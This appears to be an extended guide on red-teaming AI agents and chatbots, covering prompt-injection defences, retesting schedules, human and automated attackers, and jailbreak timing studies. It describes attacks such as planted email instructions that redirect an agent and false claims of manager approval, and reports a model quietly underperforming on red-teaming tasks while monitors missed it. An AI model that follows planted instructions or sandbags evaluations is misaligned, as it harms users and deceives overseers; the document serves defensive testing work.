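Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences, in which an agent decides what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. They expected their attacks to fail against these defences in most of their scenarios, so the 12 defences exclude some of those most likely to survive. But such an agent can't make a complete plan for some jobs, such as reading an email and dealing with whatever it says. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also concludes that these designs avoid the attack but lose the flexibility that makes agents useful.

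Other defences let the agent plan freely but check its actions with ordinary code. One of them, Progent, compares each tool call with a set of rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically to get past Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks, 27% instead of 45%.

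This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers tried only one handwritten attack on one small model. They suspect that disguising the instruction from Progent also made the agent less likely to follow it. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a plan-then-execute defence to agents that type commands into a computer. Nine of ten comparisons showed no clear difference between agents with and without a defence. Rules that work for a banking tool may be too loose for a command line, where one permitted command can do many things.

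*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when it can recognise exactly what it must block, such as a password. Dangerous advice can take any form, so the same approach would not stop most jailbreaks.

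Models themselves have also become better at resisting attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 to resist their attacker model, GPT-Red, then had GPT-Red attack it in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, where the success rate was below 4%. A differently built attacker might do better, since GPT-5.6 had been trained against this one. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in 87% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios and the full 320 in 66%, with Google's protections outside the model switched off. The two results can't show which model is safer, because the attackers and tasks differed.

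A low success rate can also mean that the attack was broken. *RAISED* (2026) describes a new defence whose developers tried an adaptive attack that scored zero on nearly every attempt. Those scores gave the attack no signal for improving, so the developers did not count its failure as evidence for their defence. A simple precaution is to run the same attack on the undefended system first. Narisetty and colleagues did this and found that the attack had a 0% success rate on one group of office tasks even without Progent, so those tasks couldn't show whether Progent helped.

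### When to test again

A retesting plan should list the events that trigger a new test. One for the furniture shop might look like this:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Everything, before switching to it |
| The agent gets a new tool, data source or type of input | New attacks through that route, and old attacks that aim at the new action |
| The team changes a safeguard or the agent's instructions | Old attacks, adaptive attacks on the change, and harmless requests |
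| Someone reports an incident or publishes a new method | The team's own versions of the attack |
| Three months pass without any of these | Adaptive attacks with the best attacker model available |

Since no event marks an unannounced change, the team can check for one by sending the model the same 200 attacks every week, with the same settings, and counting the successes. A rise from 8 successes to 18 would be just large enough to suggest a real change. With the usual 5% threshold, a weekly check will give two or three false alarms a year, so the team should repeat the check before investigating. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the shop should do so and switch only after a full test.

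The team should keep every attack that has ever worked and run it again after each change. Software engineers call these regression tests. They take little effort to run and catch updates that bring back old weaknesses, but passing them is no evidence that a model will resist new attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, yet their own attack eventually succeeded against Argon in 34% of scenarios.

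The team should also save the tools that produced its attacks, including the attacker model's instructions, the scoring method and the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues couldn't rerun most published adaptive attacks on new models because the attacks' developers had withheld the code or the attacker model for fear of misuse.

The shop will learn about some new attacks from its own fraud cases and complaints, and about others from outsiders. To encourage outsiders to report them, the shop can publish an address for reports, say which systems people may test and promise not to take action against anyone who follows the rules. Larger companies, such as Anthropic, also pay for reports. If a weakness is in the model rather than the shop's own rules, the shop should tell the supplier privately and give it time to respond before publishing details. Timm and colleagues sent the full transcripts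 of their successful jailbreaks only to the companies affected.

Companies quickly block the exact wording of well-known prompts, so published attacks are useful mainly for the ideas behind them. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and for this reason usually wrote their own versions.

**Telling a fix from a patch.** Rando and colleagues note that developers often respond to a reported attack by training or filtering against that specific attack. Suppose the shop's agent pays a refund when a customer falsely says that a manager has approved it. After the team changes the agent, it should try:

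- the original message;
- twenty rewordings of it, some in other languages;
- the same trick with another goal, such as getting a stranger's address;
- other tricks with the same goal, such as a forged delivery note;
- honest messages from customers whose refunds a manager really did approve.

If the original message fails but nine of the rewordings work, the team has patched only one prompt. If the rewordings fail and the address trick works, the change protects refunds, but the agent still acts on false claims of authority. If honest customers can't get refunds either, the agent may be refusing any request that mentions a manager. As with the held-back test seeds, the people who made the change shouldn't see the rewordings beforehand.

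Wallace and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding from this training, then tested the model on them. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, so the training helped against unfamiliar attacks, but many still worked.

Cunningham and colleagues redesigned a safeguard after attackers found a general way round it. Anthropic's earlier system checked requests and replies separately, so attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces or had the model answer in code words. The new classifier read each reply together with the request. Red teamers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. At the old rate, they would be expected to find about four, and would find two or fewer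 by chance about one time in five. The redesign addressed the cause of the problem, but it would take more testing to show that it worked.

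## Testing with human attackers

Anthropic's evidence for its redesigned classifier came partly from people who spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it. The strength of that evidence depends on who the people were, what they could see and what they stood to gain. These factors vary between the five main kinds of human tester. The entries below are typical, but individual programmes differ.

| Testers | Access | Time | Incentive | Failures they tend to find |
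|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Widest, including unfinished safeguards | Months, shared among many products | A salary, whatever they find | Mistakes familiar from earlier products, and flaws in how the parts fit together |
| Contracted experts | Whatever the contract allows | Days to weeks | A fee, and perhaps another contract | Harms in the fields they know, and ways past particular safeguards |
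| Government evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to, sometimes very deep | Days to weeks, sometimes continuing after release | A salary and public duty | Universal jailbreaks for the gravest kinds of misuse |
| Bounty hunters | Usually the ordinary product | As long as they think it worthwhile | Payment for each accepted finding | Whatever the rules cover and pay best for |
| Contest entrants | A simulated setting with fixed goals | Weeks, mostly spare time | Prizes and reputation | Many variations on attacks that score points |

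### Employees, contractors and civil servants

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018 from cybersecurity experts. The team has attacked more than 100 generative AI products, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's own baddie team 'attacked' more than 100 generative AI products*. People with that much practice recognise mistakes they have seen before, and they can ask the engineers how a system works. But they may also share the engineers' assumptions and can find it awkward to delay a colleague's launch.

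Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to attack it, starting on 3 June 2026. The testers could read the reasoning of the monitor model that decides whether to block a reply, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker sees only a refusal and has to guess which part of the system caused it. The organisations had also worked on earlier OpenAI models, so they already had techniques to try. They looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI then tested the ones they found on long hacking tasks, because an intruder needs the model's help over dozens or hundreds of turns.

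OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prototypes of its biological safeguards to test, along with its internal policy guidance and "helpful-only" versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off individual safeguards on request. If an attack fails against two safeguards together, testers can then find out which one stopped it and work on that one alone. Some jailbreaks get an answer but make it worse, and testers can check for this by comparing the answer with one from the helpful-only version.

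AISI has roughly 100 employees and no regulatory power, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so it depends on companies' cooperation. It concentrates on weapons, hacking and the manipulation of people, so a company that wants to check whether its chatbot gives bad mortgage advice will have to find other testers.

### Paying for each flaw

Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that Microsoft offered up to $5 million in a bug bounty contest for flaws in its cloud and AI products, with 50% extra for severe ones, and had paid out $1.6 million in the previous contest. A bounty attracts people the company would not have thought to hire. But it pays nothing for a week of careful work that finds no flaw, so bounty hunters have good reason to avoid testing strong safeguards.

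Suppose a bounty hunter could earn $50 an hour elsewhere and expects finding a jailbreak to take 200 hours. She needs a reward of $10,000 to break even, and more if someone else might claim it first or the company might reject her report. If the reward is $5,000 and nobody claims it, the safeguard may be strong or the reward may be too low. The company can learn more by raising the reward in stages and recording how many people try at each amount.

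### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The search ends when an attack draws out forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long. The attacks worked almost equally well, with compliance rates of 98% and 89%.

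AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The time it took varied widely, even among recent models:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Other harmful requests and biological ones, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, on biological requests | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

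Companies have added extra monitoring for biology. Biology also has fewer innocent uses than many other subjects, so blocking requests there does less damage. Protection can be uneven even within a single category of misuse, and the AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

In a large public contest, more capable models were not much harder to attack. Scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, credits targeted investment for most of the improvement in robustness. Buyers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be better at resisting attacks.

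In May 2026 The Star reported that AISI had got past the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest chatbot, in about six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks for agents. Six hours for hacking may well be progress, since requests outside biology had taken 10 minutes on one model in the 2025 comparison. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biology, so it isn't directly comparable. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

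AISI also found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours, though it could see the monitor's reasoning, as the private testers could. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, had a refusal rate of 91.5% on OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement on those jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one.

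*AI Security Leaderboard*, in which Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks, also estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that expert testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Another group of experts, however, repeatedly broke GPT-5.6 within hours. The groups may have differed in skill and access, and OpenAI was fixing reported attacks in the meantime.

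### What an hour measures

Measuring how many hours it takes to break a model is more informative than recording only whether it can be broken, because every model AISI tested could be. The time also affects who will complete an attack, since someone with one free evening may give up on one that takes seven hours. A developer can use the figure in the kind of risk calculation that Clymer and colleagues describe.

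The time an attack takes depends on the tester as much as on the model. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public. A tester who hadn't heard of it might have needed several hours, and the gap between the two models would have looked much smaller. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one its expert found, but the novice may need only minutes if the expert's attack leaks.

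How long an attack takes also depends on the attackers' tools. The Star describes four AISI experts using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions for a biological weapon. Attackers can do far more in an hour with that program than in an hour of typing. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric" and says his team's attacks become more sophisticated each time the defences improve. If so, a model that withstands attack for seven hours in 2026 is probably stronger than one that did so in 2025.

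The time a tester takes to break a model also depends on luck. Suppose a tester has the same chance of success in every hour, and two models are equally hard to break. If the tester searches once for a successful attack on each model, the two search times will differ at least ten-fold in about 18% of cases, and at least 40-fold in about 5%. One 40-fold difference is therefore decent evidence that one model is harder to break, but one ten-fold difference is weak evidence. Having three or four experts attack each model separately would help, though few organisations have that many to spare.

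### How contests scale

A contest is good for finding attacks that most people would miss. If each entrant has a 2% chance of thinking of a particular attack, 50 entrants working separately have a 64% chance of finding it, and 200 have a 98% chance. Adding entrants doesn't help if none of them has the knowledge the attack requires.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a contest in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, only about 3%, but most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. For an attacker who can send a hundred messages, the number of attempts needed matters more than the overall success rate. AISI used robustness scores from the same contest when it compared robustness with capability.

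Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that entrants in the first contest broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours. Clever entrants could usually break even those within about a day, and the most successful entrant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

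Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hiding instructions where an AI agent would read them, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. The prizes average about $20 for each of the Arena's roughly 15,000 members. Most entrants can expect to win nothing, which favours people who have spare time and enjoy the work.

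Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In 2024 an entrant only had to talk a chatbot into saying something. Now they may have to set up a test environment and plant text on a web page for an agent to find. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company recruits testers and sells their work. The community hasn't shrunk, although he says it would have without a lot of effort. But Gray Swan measures its size by counting people in its Discord chat channel, many of whom may never have attacked an agent.

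Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has certificates, permanent exercises for beginners, and a route to paid testing for the best performers. This should produce more people who can attack agents, but it will do less to find people who know how a pension fund works or what a Khmer speaker would find threatening.

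### Who is missing from the pool

Finding many of the most dangerous failures requires specialist knowledge, several languages or an understanding of a particular region, and no single company's team has all of these, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. In the Singapore exercise, for example, experts from India added caste to the list of biases to test for. But the people most likely to hear about a jailbreaking contest already follow AI closely and read English.

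In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance. The alliance funds 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on how they use the money. It also includes a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's red team for work that needs expertise in a particular language, field or type of attack.

The gifts are small. The University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026) and a group at New York University (NYU, 2026) each received $25,000. If every laboratory got the same, the total would be $450,000. One gift would pay an AISI researcher on the top ordinary salary of £145,000 a year for about seven weeks.

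Because the gifts have no conditions, the laboratories can study problems that don't interest Microsoft, but they also don't have to test anything. The network of specialists is therefore more likely to fill gaps in actual tests. Microsoft didn't announce the network's size or pay rates. An outsider could judge its progress by asking how many languages and professions were represented among the specialists who tested the latest product, and whether those specialists found anything the permanent team had missed.

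Governments compete with AI companies for testers. The Star reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their job a "tour of duty". An institute that relies on such sacrifices may attract very committed testers but lose them just as they become good at the work.

### Strain and legal risk

Red teaming can be distressing because testers have to think of abuse, type it and coax the model into making it worse, perhaps for weeks, whereas content moderators read what strangers have written. Ganguli and colleagues told their crowdworkers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and the workers generally said in a survey that they enjoyed the task. But they could choose their topics and leave when they liked, so the survey is much weaker evidence about how the work affects an employee of an outsourcing firm who tests for child abuse content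 all day and needs the wages.

Employers can rotate testers off the most distressing topics, limit their hours, and pay for counselling for contractors as well as staff. Testers should be able to stop without losing money, which is hard to arrange if they are paid only when an attack succeeds. If every tester avoids a topic, the team should report it as untested.

Outside testers also face legal risks, which a contest or bounty reduces by giving permission in advance. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the rules for reporting software flaws could work for AI safeguards. Written permission for testers should specify methods and topics as well as systems.

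A company can authorize testing only on its own systems. If a tester plants instructions on an airline's website to see whether an AI assistant follows them, the assistant's maker can't authorize the tampering. The company also can't waive criminal law, so tests for child abuse material need a legal exemption.

Confidentiality agreements are another difficulty. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes with unguarded models, and Kahn reports that participants are vetted and sign such agreements. The agreements stop successful attacks from spreading, but a tester who finds a dangerous flaw may be unable to warn anyone else if the company ignores it. A fair agreement would set a date after which the tester can at least say that the flaw exists.

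### Short windows before release

If outside evaluators get only five days with a model before its release, two testers working seven hours a day have 70 hours between them. That is plenty of time to find an attack that takes six hours to find. If an attack takes an average of 200 hours to find, they have about a 30% chance of finding it, assuming the chance stays the same from hour to hour. The testers also spend part of the week getting the connection to work and learning how the model behaves.

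The company needs time to fix what the testers find, and the testers then need time to attack the fix. With GPT-5.5, an error in one test version prevented AISI from checking the final safeguards. A company with a fixed launch date could reserve the last third of the testing period for retesting. It could also let the testers continue after launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

### Choosing testers and deciding when to stop

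The threat models should determine who does the testing. The furniture shop worries about a dishonest customer and about a fraudster who hides instructions in delivery notes. Two people from the complaints department should play the customer, because they will know more about customers' tricks than an expert jailbreaker. The shop should hire someone who has attacked agents before to play the fraudster. It also needs testers who speak its customers' languages, and nobody should test a part that they built.

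The shop can check its testers by planting flaws. Suppose it secretly adds ten weaknesses of varying difficulty to a copy of the agent, and a tester finds three of them in a day. If that tester later finds nothing in the real agent, that is weak evidence that the agent is secure. It would be stronger evidence if the tester had found nine, at least for weaknesses like the planted ones.

The team should decide before testing starts when it will stop, because otherwise it will tend to stop when the money runs out or the results look good. One possible rule is to test each threat model until 60 hours of work by skilled attackers have passed without a new kind of failure. If the team changes a safeguard in the meantime, the count goes back to zero.

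A simple calculation helps in choosing the number of hours. If a tester's chance of success is the same in every hour, the chance of finding nothing in *N* hours is

P(no success) = e^(−N/T)

where *T* is the average time to a success. This probability falls to 5% when *N* is about three times *T*. Sixty hours without a success therefore make it unlikely that these testers would need less than 20 hours on average. For the 1,700 hours on Anthropic's classifier, the equivalent figure is about 570 hours, for a jailbreak that answers all eight questions in full detail.

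The calculation wrongly treats all hours of testing as alike. A report of "no jailbreak found in 60 hours" could truthfully describe 60 customers who each spend an hour or one specialist who spends 60 hours. The customers will mostly try the same obvious things, while the specialist can build on earlier failed attempts, especially if they can see which filter blocked them.

The total hours spent on red teaming can be a poor measure of how thoroughly a model was tested. OpenAI said it had spent about 5,000 hours red teaming GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025, yet at least three outside groups soon reported jailbreaks, according to SC Media. The total covered internal and external testing, and on its own it doesn't show how many hours went to any one kind of harm or how skilled the testers were.

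A useful report gives enough detail for readers to compare the testers with the attackers they are worried about. For example, it might read: "Two specialists, each with three years' experience of attacking agents, spent 60 hours on the version released on 4 March. They could see the filter's decisions and used an attacker model. They did not obtain another customer's address."

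## Testing with automated attackers

A specialist who types every message may try a few dozen attacks in an afternoon, while software can try thousands. This software comes in three kinds. Scanners send a list of known attacks, frameworks let testers assemble their own, and attacker models change their approach based on the target's replies.

### Scanners, frameworks and attacker models

One popular scanner is garak, a free program from the chip company NVIDIA. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare it to Nmap, a tool that sends messages to a computer network to discover what is running there. Each probe sends prompts designed to trigger one kind of failure, and garak's detectors check the replies. For example, one probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, since a criminal could publish malware under the invented name. The detector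 looks up each recommended package in a public register.

A scanner finds known weaknesses with little effort and can repeat the same test on every new version of a model, but it can't find an attack that nobody has added to its list. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a set plan makes an audit brittle and covers only part of the possible inputs. Some detectors only search for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", so they miss harmful replies that don't use those phrases. By default garak collects only five replies to each prompt, so a scan will also miss most rare failures.

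Microsoft's *PyRIT* is a framework that includes a scanner, but testers can also combine its parts in code or attack a system by hand through a browser. The furniture shop's team could connect a model that writes customers' complaints, another that translates them into Polish, and a check of the payment log, then leave the program running overnight. The failures they find will depend on which parts they thought to connect. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team used PyRIT to move from fully manual probing to testing with automated support. Testing at scale also helped the team estimate how likely a failure was.

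An attacker model can find wordings and sequences of messages that no tester wrote down. But someone has to give it a goal, so it is unlikely to find harms outside that goal.

The three kinds of software increasingly overlap. PyRIT can run adaptive attacks over several turns, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes more than 190 probes, some of them adaptive. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a team "ran garak" unless it names the probes.

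### How an attacker model learns

The simplest method is to prompt an ordinary language model to attack the target. The tester gives it a goal, such as getting a refund for a sofa without returning it, and perhaps some examples of persuasive tactics. After each attempt, the program shows the model the target's reply and a judge's score, and the model writes another message. The model's weights don't change, so it carries nothing over to the next goal unless it can keep notes.

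Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights so that it repeats whatever earned high rewards. The reward usually depends on the judge's score. If only complete success earns a reward, a new attacker may make thousands of attempts without learning anything.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a way to give an attacker model more feedback. The target was the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Before finalizing an injection, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The record might show, for instance, that the agent read the instruction but treated it as suspicious. The attacker then revises the draft and repeats the process several times.

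In one attack that this system found, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. During the task, the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it has a good chance of finding such weaknesses before they do. For the same reason, its success rate probably overstates what an outsider could achieve.

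### Why attackers repeat one trick

An ordinary reward gives an attacker model as much for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first, although a red team learns almost nothing from the hundredth. If one trick works 60% of the time and another works 50%, the model gets the most reward by never using the weaker one. Training strengthens this habit, because a model that rarely tries other tricks rarely gets any reward from them. Perez and colleagues' attacker, which put the word "invisible" in most of its questions, was an early example. Lin and colleagues note that automated search methods scale well but often lack diversity.

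One remedy is to pay extra for attacks that differ from earlier ones:

reward = S + λN

Here *S* is the judge's score, *N* is the attack's novelty, and *λ* sets how much novelty counts. Software can calculate *N* as 1 minus the attack's similarity in meaning to the closest earlier successful attack. The scores below are invented.

| Attack | S | N | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
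| Old trick in new words | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| New trick that partly works | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The old trick gets the highest reward when there is no novelty term. Including the term gives the new trick the highest reward, but it also makes gibberish score higher than the old trick. Multiplying the terms fixes this. With a reward of S × (1 + 2N), gibberish scores 0, the old trick scores 0.99 and the new trick scores 1.20.

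Measures of novelty can also be wrong. The software may count a Polish translation of an old attack as new, or treat two different attacks as the same because both are polite emails on the same topic.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set a minimum level of variety instead of paying a bonus for it. Their system looks for a set of prompts *A* that maximises

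Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Vⱼ(pᵢ), subject to D(A) ≥ δ and C(A) ≥ γ

*Vⱼ(pᵢ)* is the score of prompt *pᵢ* in threat category *j*, and *wⱼ* is the weight of that category. *D* measures how varied the prompts are, and *C* is the share of categories with at least one success. If *γ* is 1, finding many data leaks can't make up for finding no misuse of tools.

This system found 47 weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. With the same number of queries, an earlier automated method found 23, fixed templates found 18 and human experts found 12. The experiment covered only one fairly small model, so the advantage over the experts may not hold against a heavily defended product.

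### What persistence achieves

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker model gains from trying again. Their benchmark, presented at ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios in which a target model has a job to do and the attacker can insert some text. In one, the target decides whether to accept a research paper and the attacker writes the author's response to the reviewers.

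Each of three models attacked itself and the other two, with five battles per scenario for each pairing, or 945 battles in total. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see earlier rounds, but the target could not.

| Target | Attacker succeeded in the first round | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

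A test that stopped after one message would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, so it would probably have been higher in longer battles.

The attackers needed information from earlier attempts as well as extra attempts. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history won none. In another experiment, letting the target remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A red team should therefore check whether a real attacker could clear the target's memory by opening a new chat after each refusal.

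Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same target, but in only 12% on a different one. So a team should run its attacker model against the model it actually uses. It should also run each saved attack several times in regression tests, because one failed attempt doesn't show that an update fixed anything.

Different attacker models have different strengths. As an attacker, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles and GPT-5.4 won only 17. But in a scenario where the attacker uses fake authority to get free items from an in-game shop, GPT-5.4 won 8 of 15 battles and Opus won none of 15, though Opus won 10 of 45 in a later experiment.

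Together, the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. But they also fought three times as many battles, so the gain may not come from using different attackers. Inputs counted as distinct if they weren't identical, so many of them may have used the same trick.

### The gap between attacker and target

A more capable attacker model usually does better, but its success also depends on the target's capability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four published attack methods. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. For each pair, they counted how many of 50 HarmBench requests the attacker got the target to answer within 25 attempts.

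The attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. The targets' vulnerability fell slowly as their scores approached that of the strongest attacker, then quickly once they passed it. Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve, whose median version is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

Here *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, and logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)). The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The curve predicts that this attacker would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scored 40%, 31% against a target with the same score as the attacker, and 9% against a target that scored 80%.

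Four early Llama models didn't fit the curve. They were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, probably because of intensive safety training. The AI Security Institute's contest data showed only a weak link between capability and robustness. This is compatible with the curve because the contest entrants were people who could invent new methods, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers used four fixed ones.

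Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. They represented a human attacker by an exam score of 89.8%, a crude substitute for a person who can learn from other testers, keep trying for months and use an attacker model as a tool. Their own results suggest that the exam is an incomplete measure of attacking ability, since attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering.

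### Costs, refusals and false wins

Persistent attackers need many queries. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the 837 battles that the attackers lost took about 12,500 rounds, or more than 100 for every battle they won. Each round takes a lot of computation if the target is an agent that needs dozens of steps to finish a task.

Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the judge that gave the attacker feedback hardly affected the success rate over 25 attempts. Better judges helped only in picking out the best attempt. A team can therefore save money by using a cheap judge during the attack and a better one afterwards.

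Attacker models may also refuse to carry out attacks. Panfilov and colleagues retrained theirs on about 1,500 harmful examples to prevent refusals. Outsiders can generally do this only with open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that refusals limited what their attackers could find and recommend using human testers as well.

A team can see when an attacker model refuses a task, but may not notice when it holds back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks without disclosing this, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If an attacker model does this, the target looks more secure than it is. To check for it, the team can run the attacker on a copy of the target with known weaknesses, or compare its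 results with those of an older attacker model. If the older model does better, the team should find out why before taking the newer one's failed attacks as evidence that the target is secure.

The opposite problem is an attacker that wins without causing harm. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the target drafts replies to customers, and the attacker wins if any reply contains a certain referral code. A reply to the attacker's own message counts, even if no other customer would see the code. This scenario produced 30 of the 108 wins in the main experiment.

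In another scenario, the target reviews insecure code, and some attackers won approval by repairing the code first. When the researchers excluded every approval that might have involved repaired code, the total fell from 108 wins to 97. Training on a reward that counts these false wins would teach an attacker model to produce more of them. To catch them, people should read a sample of the highest-scoring attacks during training, and a judge not used in training should score the final results.

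Automated attackers also find strings of symbols that no person would think to write. Whether these matter depends on the threat model. The furniture shop's dishonest customer couldn't compute such a string, but he could copy one from a forum. Reporting these attacks separately is better than discarding them, since a filter may stop them without stopping attacks in ordinary language.

### Have machines caught up with experts?

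By late 2026, automated attackers had matched or overtaken individual experts on some tasks, mainly those with a precise goal and quick feedback. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its Atlas attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither its human red teaming nor outside reports. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used GPT-Red, an attacker model, to strengthen GPT-5.6 but kept the attacker for internal use because it worked too well to release.

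Large groups of people may still find more attacks than a single automated system, as the contestants did in a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. That comparison is now old, and the attacker models that Google DeepMind and OpenAI described in 2026 are probably much stronger than the automated search in that study.

Panfilov and colleagues point out that human testers discovered some widely effective tactics, such as splitting a request into pieces, that automated methods had not found on their own. People also still have to decide which harms to look for. An attacker model can try a thousand ways to get a refund, but someone at the shop has to realise that a stranger's address needs protecting too.

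### Dividing the work

People should write the threat models and goals, then spend the first few hours attacking by hand. When they find a trick that works, an attacker model can try it in hundreds of forms and against every other goal to measure how often it works. People then read the successes and discard any that don't actually meet the goal. If they find an unfamiliar tactic, they can describe it in general terms and give it to the attacker model as a new starting point. Lin and colleagues recommend this kind of exchange, in which people use their strategies to guide the search and find new ones in its results. After each update, an automated scanner can check for old weaknesses.

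Here is a possible budget for the furniture shop. All the prices and quantities are invented.

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software | 24 hours | £60 | £1,440 |
| Scanner | 20,000 replies | £0.01 | £200 |
| Two attacker models | 12,000 rounds | £0.05 | £600 |
| Skilled human testers | 40 hours | £80 | £3,200 |
| Reading 360 apparent successes | 30 hours | £40 | £1,200 |
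| Attacker models again, after fixes | 12,000 rounds | £0.05 | £600 |
| Human testers again, after fixes | 10 hours | £80 | £800 |
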